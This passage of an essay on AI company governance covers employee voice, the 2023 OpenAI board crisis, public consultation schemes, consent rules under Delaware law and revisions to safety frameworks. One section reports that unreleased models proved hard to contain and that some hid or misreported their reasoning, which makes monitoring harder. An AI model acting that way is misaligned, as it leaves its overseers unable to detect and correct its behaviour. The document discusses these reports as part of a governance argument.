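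This research weakens the argument that giving employees a formal role would ruin an AI developer. It provides very little evidence on whether employees would make the developer's models safer, because it measures wages, investment and jobs rather than harm to people outside the company. The clearest comparison is also limited to small companies where employees were always in a minority.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a discouraging example of such harm. The company installed software in about 11 million cars that made them appear cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. Employees held half the supervisory board's seats throughout, but it took American regulators to expose the fraud in 2015. The employee representatives may not have known about it, but some engineers did, and having employees on the board was not enough to bring that knowledge to light.

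### Four days at OpenAI

In November 2023, the only OpenAI employees on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company were three senior managers: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Four votes out of six is exactly two thirds, so the dismissal would have passed under a two-thirds rule.

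The directors gave almost no further explanation. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, so the employees could leave without much harm to their careers. Other investors also pressured the directors, and some considered suing them.

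Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had voted for it left, though D'Angelo stayed. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary.

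On a favourable reading, the employees corrected a mistake. They worked with Altman every day, and about nine in ten of them opposed a decision that the directors had made quickly and barely explained. The review also criticised the directors for acting in haste, without warning the main people affected or making a full inquiry. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people to do its work, which would have done little for the nonprofit's mission.

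A less favourable reading is that employees' financial interests overrode the board's oversight. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information, including about the company's safety processes. She also said that staff had heard they must choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him.

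The letter doesn't show which reading is right. Colleagues could see who had signed, and the demand combined several questions, such as whether Altman was honest, whether the directors were competent and whether the company would survive. The employees' financial interests and their opinion of Altman also both favoured signing. More than 700 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 700 independent judgements would be. A secret ballot after the directors had explained themselves would have been more informative, especially if the share sale had been guaranteed either way.

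OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and the employees had no right to stop them, but the directors could not run the company without its staff. Any committee that blocks a valuable release could face the same problem. If most researchers think the refusal is wrong and a rival offers them jobs, the committee may have to give in or lose the people who make the company's models safe. Researchers could also push for caution by threatening to leave over a release they thought dangerous.

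### Employees who doubt their own models

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which makes it harder for monitors to catch bad behaviour.

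The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to use the strongest models only internally and sell only products built with them. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

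Two dozen sources are too few to show what most of the staff think, particularly since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But their doubts deserve some weight because voicing them seems to go against their financial interest. The article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delayed release could have cost employees a lot of money. This applies less to anyone who had already sold their shares, or who thought that talk of extremely powerful models would attract investors. Several of the people Mills interviewed also feared that executives would put profits before safety, which suggests that they don't think raising concerns internally is enough.

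Employees of AI developers have few formal ways to share in decisions. Anthropic's employee shares carry votes only on limited matters, and OpenAI's employees have nothing comparable to a German list of decisions that require consent. Forming a union is one alternative. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's sales of AI and cloud services to the Israeli military, and to its decision that February to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. They wanted influence over how customers used the models, as well as over their own working conditions.

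The law gives a union little help in winning a say over what an AI developer builds or sells. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but not over military contracts. American employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but can mostly decide alone what to make and sell. A union could still ask for a say over releases, and its members could refuse to work or threaten to leave. Their power would then depend mainly on how hard they were to replace, as it did for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

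### Why a refusal tells more than an approval

The employees who know a model best often have a financial stake in its release. A researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if blocking the release lowered the share price by 5%.

This conflict affects approvals and refusals differently. Suppose seven employees review a model. As in the earlier voting example, each independently forms the right opinion 80% of the time. But because they own shares, half of those with doubts approve anyway. The table shows how each employee votes.

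| | Safe model | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Employee approves | 90% | 60% |
| Employee refuses | 10% | 40% |

An approval now multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5 (90 divided by 60), compared with four when employees vote honestly. A simple majority of the seven would approve 71% of unsafe models, up from 3.3%. But a refusal is as informative as before, because employees still refuse an unsafe model four times as often as a safe one.

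The calculation assumes that the same share of doubters will stay quiet for money whether or not the model is dangerous. If people find serious doubts harder to suppress than minor ones, refusals are even stronger evidence of danger. They are weaker evidence if employees refuse for other reasons, such as wanting higher pay or fearing that the model might replace them. Volkswagen's employees had such reasons, and an AI developer's staff might come to have them as models do more of their work.

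A company could try to remove the conflict by excluding people with a large financial stake from the vote. German law similarly bars supervisory board members from voting on a listed company's large transactions with a related party, such as a controlling shareholder, if their ties to that party raise concerns about a conflict of interest. At an AI developer, though, excluding people with large stakes might rule out most senior researchers, who are often best able to judge a model. A secret ballot would let them use their knowledge in the decision and at least protect them from pressure by managers and colleagues.

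Employees are therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for giving final approval. If a few of them could force an independent review before a release, as a single member of a German supervisory board can force a meeting, the company would hear the most informative doubts. But it could not infer from a lack of objections that the model was safe. Employees would also have to understand what they saw, and OpenAI's staff did not when they first noticed its agents communicating in May 2026.

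## What happens when users or the public are asked?

Companies that ask their users or the public for a decision usually keep the right to ignore the answer. In 2009, Facebook promised its users binding votes if turnout reached a set level, but turnout never came close. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, gave outside groups the power to block some of its decisions, but they had not blocked any by July 2026. AI developers have asked several thousand people how chatbots should behave, but are not known to have asked whether to train or release a model.

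### Facebook's three votes

A Facebook rule from April 2009 required a vote of all users on any policy change that drew more than 7,000 comments (Reason, 2012). The result bound the company only if more than 30% of users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | About 200 million | 0.32% | About 75% for the new policies | Adopted them |
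| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them anyway |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them anyway and ended voting |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), Facebook decided to treat the first vote as valid despite the turnout. This didn't require the company to change its plans, because voters had backed its new policies. In June and December 2012, voters opposed its changes by about seven to one, and Facebook applied the 30% turnout rule. The June figures come from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and the December figures come from *Our Site Governance Vote*, a statement by Facebook vice president Schrage (2012).

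Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the December vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. But a binding result required about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times as many as voted in the seven days allowed. Facebook had said in 2009 that it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30% three years later. Researchers had already dismissed the first vote as "democracy theatre".

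The rule also gave people who liked a change no reason to vote for it, because staying at home helped keep turnout below 30%, which left Facebook free to decide. The votes cast are therefore poor evidence of what a billion users wanted. A random sample of 1,000 users would have measured their opinion to within about three percentage points, but the 668,872 voters were volunteers, whose views could differ from those of users as a whole by any amount.

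The December changes also both abolished voting and let Facebook combine users' data with data from Instagram, and users had to accept or reject them as a package. Comments had slightly more effect than votes. Schrage wrote that user comments and discussions with regulators had led Facebook to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies.

### ICANN's Empowered Community

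The US government oversaw ICANN, a Californian nonprofit, until 2016. Since then, five bodies have shared certain powers over it as the "Empowered Community". They represent the organisations that distribute internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, groups concerned with general domains such as .com, ordinary internet users, and governments. ICANN (2026) told a public forum that the five can enforce their powers under Californian law.

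The thresholds are in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*:

| Action by the Empowered Community | Bodies that must support it | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw, a change to the founding articles, or a major sale of assets | 3 | The proposal fails |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 | The change takes effect |
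| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 | The budget or plan takes effect |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 3 | The director stays |
| Remove the whole board except the president | 4 | The board stays |

Any two bodies can also block an action by objecting to it. Fundamental bylaws cover matters such as ICANN's mission and how it chooses directors. Changing one requires a three-quarters supermajority of ICANN's board and the consent of the Empowered Community, which is outside the board.

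To reject an ICANN budget, somebody must persuade one of the five bodies to adopt a petition within 21 days. That body then has seven days to find a second supporter. If it does, ICANN holds a public forum within 21 days, and the five bodies have another 21 days to decide, for a total of up to 70 days. Approving a fundamental change requires no petition and takes up to 51 days, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting. If the board disobeys a decision, the community can demand mediation and then an independent review.

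The Empowered Community used its approval power in July 2026, when four of its five bodies approved changes to how often ICANN reviews some of its technical work, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). But ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025) records that the community had never voted against a fundamental change or rejected an ordinary one.

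Attempts to challenge ICANN's board have failed early. In 2025 the body for ordinary users tried to overturn ICANN's decision to postpone a review of its own accountability, but no other body supported it and one objected (Kevin Murphy, *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, 2025). Murphy described this as the first attempt to use the community's powers against ICANN. A year later the same body petitioned against a bylaw change that would pause such reviews. The petition lapsed because nobody else supported it within seven days (Wheeler, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, 2026). The address organisations had asked their members for views and received none in favour (Number Resource Organization, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026).

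An approval right may work even if nobody has used it to refuse a proposal, because the board can avoid proposals it expects to lose. In 2024, ICANN dropped a bylaw change after public comments showed little support, before the five bodies had to vote. Alternatively, the thresholds and deadlines may be too demanding. The evidence fits both explanations, and the two failed petitions concerned procedural matters on which the other bodies may simply have disagreed.

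For an AI developer, the most useful feature is that inaction blocks some decisions and lets others through. Publishing a model's parameters could require active approval, like a fundamental bylaw, while a reversible change to a product could go ahead unless several groups objected. The 51 days would be a serious drawback, since they are longer than the six-week training delay that Amodei called "very substantial". ICANN's five bodies are also organised interest groups with their own staff and procedures, whereas the people a dangerous model might harm have no such organisation.

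### What AI developers have asked

In 2023 OpenAI offered grants for "democratic inputs to AI". It picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, and gave each $100,000 to test ways of letting the public set rules for AI systems. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments would not bind it. Their main result inside the company was a team, also named Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

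Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The group was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on one another's proposed rules or added their own. The organisers turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by about half with the list Anthropic had written itself.

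Anthropic then trained a research model on the public's list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) found that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic also used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released, according to Ovadya and colleagues. The public therefore influenced a product, but Anthropic decided how much. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a 79-page constitution, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, describes as entirely different.

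The organisers kept only rules that different groups of participants supported, so they left out divisive proposals, such as putting the common good above individual rights or the reverse. This method therefore cannot be used to decide whether to publish a useful but dangerous model, because that question is divisive in the same way.

Meta's Community Forums gave people time to think about AI before giving their views, and Meta treated the results as advice. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. Meta designed the process with Stanford University. Most participants accepted human-like behaviour from chatbots if users knew they were talking to a machine. In a later forum, about 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents.

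OpenAI published the results of its largest exercise so far in August 2025 (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each request. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

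OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, and internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company changed its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The reviewers had to consider dangers that participants could not see from single conversations, such as mass political manipulation. Those dangers are a fair reason to keep a final review, but the review also meant that OpenAI judged which of the public's objections to its own rules were sound. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

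In January 2026 OpenAI published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had used or written, along with a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoVal* that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. When they used the criteria to score new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. So even a careful summary of public opinion can be a weak guide to what a particular person wants.

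All these exercises concerned a model's behaviour. Anthropic's exercise affected how it trained a model, but nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should train it. Advice on behaviour is much easier for a company to follow, because it can change a few rules without delaying a product. The exercises therefore show that ordinary people can give developers usable advice, but they provide very little evidence of what a developer would do if the public told it to stop.

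### How much power has changed hands?

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale of how far an organisation has given up its power to decide alone. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and illustrate it with rules on persuasion by AI. The last column below applies the scale to rules on releasing models.

| Level | What the public process does | Example for releases |
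|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Managers write the rules |
| 1 | Advises, when managers choose to ask | An assembly makes suggestions, and managers use what they like |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which managers can veto or amend only by a procedure fixed in advance | The assembly's rules take effect unless managers formally veto them |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | Managers must follow the assembly's rules |
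| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met | A new assembly meets whenever a model crosses a danger threshold |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Public bodies can change the threshold that calls an assembly |

The exercises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were at level 1, since the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Facebook's system looked like level 4, because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but the turnout rule kept it at level 1 in practice. ICANN is harder to place because its board writes most of the proposals, and the outside bodies can only accept or refuse them.

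One company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a developer might decide on releases at level 2 and on its model's rules of behaviour at level 4. Managers could then override the public on releases, the decisions that could do the most harm to outsiders. Under an approval right, by contrast, managers would write the proposal and the public body could refuse it.

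A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a poor process can commit an organisation to a bad decision. Besides a process's level, they assess whether its participants are representative and well informed, whether it can resist manipulation, and whether the public knows about it and accepts it. Facebook's votes would have failed several of these tests even if the company had followed the results.

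### "Strong public buy-in"

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

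The two conditions match the two reasons for seeking wider consent. Scientists must agree in order to prevent mistakes, and the public must agree because it has a right to a say. Both conditions must hold, so the public could refuse a project that scientists thought safe, but could not approve one that scientists thought dangerous. The statement does not define "strong" or explain which public must agree. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the demand is too vague to turn into policy. This is a good objection to using the text as a law, but a weaker one to the principle, because a legislature could specify a referendum or a vote of its own members.

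Polls suggest that public buy-in was a long way off in 2025. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the subject, but a Gallup survey earlier that year also found support for caution, with 80% of American adults wanting rules for AI safety even if these slowed development.

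These answers show a general preference for caution but cannot settle a particular case. "Proven safe" sounds less attractive once people know how much proof is required and what they would lose while waiting. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned delayed medical treatments or a foreign rival. Opinions may also have changed since 2025, as the technology has.

Campaigners have also gathered support from organisations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI, has endorsements from Christian groups and trade unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The alliance is unusually wide, though an organisation can endorse a text without asking its members. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower and better coordinated race. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence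 race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the institute but argued that the situation urgently required practical solutions.

### Could a citizens' assembly decide on a release?

Citizens' assemblies are groups chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Supporters say these assemblies remedy the weaknesses of polls and mass votes because members have time to learn about the issue and know that their votes count.

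A citizens' assembly can reach the same judgement as the wider public, but the public may later change its mind. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in a referendum the following year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In 2004, an assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system. In the first referendum on it, 57.7% of voters supported the change, just short of the 60% required, but only 39% did in a second referendum in 2009.

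There is less evidence on how well the public judges technical risks. Denmark has put questions about new technology to small panels of lay people since 1987, beginning with genetic engineering. The panels wrote coherent recommendations, and politicians took some of them seriously. But nobody can easily check whether a panel judged a risk correctly, particularly if the disaster it feared never happened.

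The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everybody outside an assembly would have to defer to it blindly. Its members start as ordinary citizens, but after weeks of study their opinions may differ from those of the people they resemble. Hélène Landemore, who defends assemblies, replies that elected politicians also differ from their voters, and that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. An assembly's decision could also go to a referendum, but that would add delay.

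Secrecy is a particular problem with unreleased models because the evidence might include instructions for an attack or a company's trade secrets. An assembly could hear it in private, as juries sometimes do, but a large group is more likely to leak it. If each of 100 members had an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%, compared with 7% for a panel of seven. It would be safer to let the assembly set the acceptable level of risk in public and have a few experts examine the model.

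The same division of work helps with speed. The Irish assembly spent five weekends over several months on abortion alone, and a developer may release several models in that time. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an assembly's decision could bind a company for two years, or until a model passed a particular test. The assembly would then need to meet again only when the decision expired or a model went beyond what the assembly had considered. Managers would still need the power to stop a model immediately in an emergency.

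Whoever writes the question can influence the answer, and this framing problem affects assemblies as much as polls. An assembly that must choose between two release dates cannot recommend keeping the model private. Supporters of assemblies propose independent organisers, witnesses from opposing sides and letting members call their own witnesses. These precautions work only if the organisers, rather than the developer, control the agenda. They are better than OpenAI's method, in which the company selected every request and participants judged single answers without weighing one principle against another.

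A **global public** is even harder to represent. Ovadya and colleagues argue that a lottery can work for a population of any size, and in 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. But only about one person in 140 lives in Kenya, so a worldwide lottery for 100 seats would have about an even chance of leaving patients at a Kenyan hospital with nobody from their country. An assembly of 1,000 would have about seven Kenyans. Reserving extra seats for people at special risk would give them a stronger voice, but somebody would first have to decide who they were.

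## Will a consent requirement hold when it matters?

A consent requirement matters most when a company badly wants to do something and the other party refuses. Managers may then discover that the requirement never bound them. They may also change it, argue that it does not cover the decision, or ignore it because nobody who objects has a right to sue. A well-drafted charter clause prevents most of this, but it can go too far and leave nobody able to replace a body that makes serious mistakes.

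Suppose a developer promises to publish a powerful model's parameters only if a panel of outside security experts agrees. The value of that promise depends first on where the developer writes it down.

### A promise, a contract or a charter

A company can usually withdraw a promise that appears only on its website by editing the page. For example, the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles when it restructured. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the pledge is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind OpenAI legally.

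A contract is stronger, although a Delaware case put its strength in doubt for a time. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed not to take 18 categories of action without its founder's approval, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down these approval rights. It held that together they took too much authority away from the board, and that the company should have put them in its charter.

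The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024). The resulting Section 122(18) of the state's company law lets a company promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without the approval of named people or bodies. The section also covers older contracts, unless a lawsuit over them was already pending on August 1, 2024.

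The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The court treated the rights as open to challenge but not void from the start, because the bank could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter. A challenge therefore had to come within a reasonable time, and the shareholder had waited nine years. The court did not decide whether the rights were lawful. In May it applied the same reasoning to three approval rights at another company in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026).

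For new contracts, section 122(18) matters more than either ruling, but it has limits. The company must make the contract with a current or future shareholder and must receive something in return. The panel owns no shares, but the developer could sign with a sympathetic shareholder, since the contract can require the panel's approval. A term that contradicts the charter can't be enforced against the company. The section also provides remedies only against the company, and leaves directors free to consider whether their duties require them to break the contract.

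If the shareholder learned of a planned release in time, a court might order the company to wait. After the release, the court could only award money. A shareholder like OpenAI's nonprofit, which owned 26% of the company in October 2025, would in effect pay about a quarter of its own damages.

A charter clause avoids some of these problems. If the charter requires a larger vote of directors or shareholders for a release, the Delaware Code protects that requirement from repeal by a smaller vote. But this protection covers votes by directors and by holders of shares or other voting securities, not approval by an outside panel. Read literally, the Code would let the board and an ordinary majority of shareholders delete a clause that required the panel's approval. The company could prevent this by giving the panel its own class of shares, with the approval right attached. Removing the right would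 then require a vote of that class, which the panel would control.

| Where the company makes the promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Website or published policy | Managers or the board | Usually nobody, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
| Contract with a shareholder | The company and the shareholder together | The shareholder, against the company |
| Charter | The board and the required majority of shareholders, plus the panel if it has its own class | Shareholders, including the panel if it has its own class |

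### The rule for changing the rule

Companies can also lose a protection because the state changes the law. When Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, an earlier Delaware General Assembly act of the same title made the form hard to adopt and fairly hard to leave. The legislature relaxed both requirements in 2015 and again in 2020:

| Period | Vote needed to become a public benefit corporation | Vote needed to stop being one |
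|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of each class of shares, including non-voting shares | Two thirds of each class, including non-voting shares |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two thirds of the voting shares | Two thirds of the voting shares |
| Since 2020 | A majority of the voting shares | A majority of the voting shares |

In 2014, a public benefit corporation with 60 voting and 40 non-voting shares would have needed the votes of 40 voting and 27 non-voting shares to give up its public purpose. From 2015 it would have needed only the 40 voting shares, and since 2020 it would have needed only 31 voting shares.

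The legislature had a reasonable motive for the change, since few companies can get 90% of every class to agree to anything. The form became more popular as the barriers fell, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the Delaware General Assembly's 2020 act lowered the vote for leaving as well as for joining, and it made no exception for companies that already had the form. A company that had relied on the statute lost its protection, while one that had written a two-thirds rule into its own charter could have kept it. (Delaware's constitution requires two thirds of each house to amend the company law, so legislators needed a supermajority to abolish this one.)

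A consent rule is only as strong as the easiest way around it. If a body needs *k* votes to approve a release and *r* votes to change the rule, the real requirement is the smaller of the two. Raising *k* from five to six achieves nothing if *r* stays at four. It also achieves nothing if managers can replace the body's members, or transfer the model to, or merge with, a related company that never agreed to the rule. The 2013 act closed the merger route by requiring a two-thirds vote to end the public purpose, whether by merger or by charter amendment.

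A developer could make its consent requirement harder to weaken than to strengthen by letting a simple majority add safeguards but requiring the panel's consent to remove them. It could also apply changes only to models whose training has not yet begun. Managers could then still correct a bad rule, but they could not change it to get a particular model past it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their safety policies

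Developers have mostly put their promises about models in safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, but the company removed it in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about such changes but did not need its agreement.

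Anthropic's reason was serious. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is most likely when rivals are close behind. If competition is enough reason to drop the promise, outsiders should treat the promise as a description of what the company currently intends. Anthropic did delay training later in the year without any such commitment, so dropping the commitment did not rule out a pause. Requiring the trustees' consent might not have saved the commitment, since they could have accepted Anthropic's argument, but people with no financial interest in the company would have had to decide whether that argument was good enough.

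OpenAI still has its *Preparedness Framework*, which calls for it to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold and to work with outside evaluators. Not For Private Gain found neither commitment in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the document that California can enforce. Under that document, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders but is not required to.

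If a state fines companies for breaking promises in their own frameworks, the companies' lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less. The state could avoid this by prescribing some of a framework's contents, or by requiring companies to get an independent body's consent before weakening their frameworks.

The *Preparedness Framework* was also out of date. OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year, but by September 2026 the last update was 17 months old. The text did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee belonged to the nonprofit or could halt a release. OpenAI had also planned to describe the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so. In August the company announced that it would update the framework. Meanwhile it isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access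 to networks and tools, and better protected its parameters. These may be good safeguards, but OpenAI chose them when it already had a valuable model waiting for release.

### What counts as a safety decision?

Managers can avoid a consent rule without changing it by interpreting it narrowly. OpenAI's committee has the right to approve actions relating to "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. Its agreements with the attorneys general clarify them only a little. For the purpose of directors' duties, the agreements define safety and security issues to include all actions and decisions of the committee's members. On a broad reading, anything the committee takes up is a safety matter. But the agreements also require the committee's powers to be consistent with its practice before the restructuring, which an unpublished document from September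 2024 apparently describes.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon could count as a business matter, because it is a sale to a customer, or as a safety matter, because military use of a model may endanger people. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the contract, but outsiders do not know.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, concerned similarly unclear wording. Critics claimed that the release broke California's law because the *Preparedness Framework* required certain safeguards for a model that reached the High threshold for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Whichever reading is better, OpenAI wrote the rule and was also the first to interpret it, at a time when it had a finished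 model to release.

The word "release" leaves the most room for evasion. If only releases need a panel's approval, managers can let thousands of employees use a dangerous model, connect it to the company's source code and have it help design its successor without asking the panel. They could continue for years if they sold only products made with the model. Managers might also call a launch to 10,000 customers a "preview", or present a much more capable model as an update to one the panel has already approved.

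A better rule would depend on what the model can do and what it has access to. For example, the company could need the panel's consent the first time it gives a model above a stated capability threshold access to the internet, to the company's source code or to more than 100 people. The panel, not the managers, should decide whether a doubtful case falls under the rule, because otherwise managers could avoid asking for consent. The panel might then claim authority over matters unrelated to safety. An arbitrator could settle such disputes within a few days, and the action would wait until then.

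### Who can go to court, and do they know enough?

Suppose managers break the developer's promise by publishing the parameters without asking the panel. If the promise was in a contract, the shareholder who signed the contract can sue. If it was only in a published policy, California's attorney general might seek a penalty, but the hospital patients the model endangers probably couldn't enforce it.

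Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations would not help the patients much either. Only sufficiently large shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and the directors have strong defences. Under the Delaware Code, owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest in that balancing, so a director with $50 million of shares could vote for the release and still count as disinterested. Without a conflict of interest, getting the balance wrong is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise.

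A charity could gain the right to sue a large listed developer by buying $2 million of its shares, but the court would still judge the developer by the same lenient standard. A contract with a precise trigger would be easier to enforce, because a court would only have to determine whether the panel had approved the release.

OpenAI's restructuring gave the public a stronger representative in the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain explains that, in principle, they can intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release. Senior executives must also be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter. But an attorney general has many other duties and may be reluctant to confront one of the state's most important employers. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but only after the harm had happened.

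People can't enforce a right without knowing what it is. Because the committee's contract is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the contract is still in force. The agreement requiring the company to provide the nonprofit with staff and other resources is secret too. The good reasons companies have for keeping a model's details confidential hardly apply to the text of an approval right. The critics have also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a public offering.

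### Reviewers with something to lose

A body can have a clear and enforceable right to refuse and still not use it. OpenAI's committee is part-time, has no known staff and overlaps with the commercial company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Both would have a business relationship to consider, though this does not prove that either would favour the company. The commercial company's board also decides which of its own members are independent.

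The nonprofit also has a large financial interest. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution, and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The nonprofit would spend the money on charitable work, so a committee member could sincerely believe that a quick release served the mission.

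Directors of the commercial company also have to consider the other shareholders, who can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Removal over the nonprofit's objection is therefore unlikely, but it would become easier if the nonprofit's stake shrank.

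An approval body would be more independent if its members served a single long term, held no shares in the developer or its customers, and could not work for any of them for some years afterwards. It would also need its own budget and a few technical staff whom the developer could not fire. These conditions would exclude some of the best-informed people, but the body could question them as witnesses.

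### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

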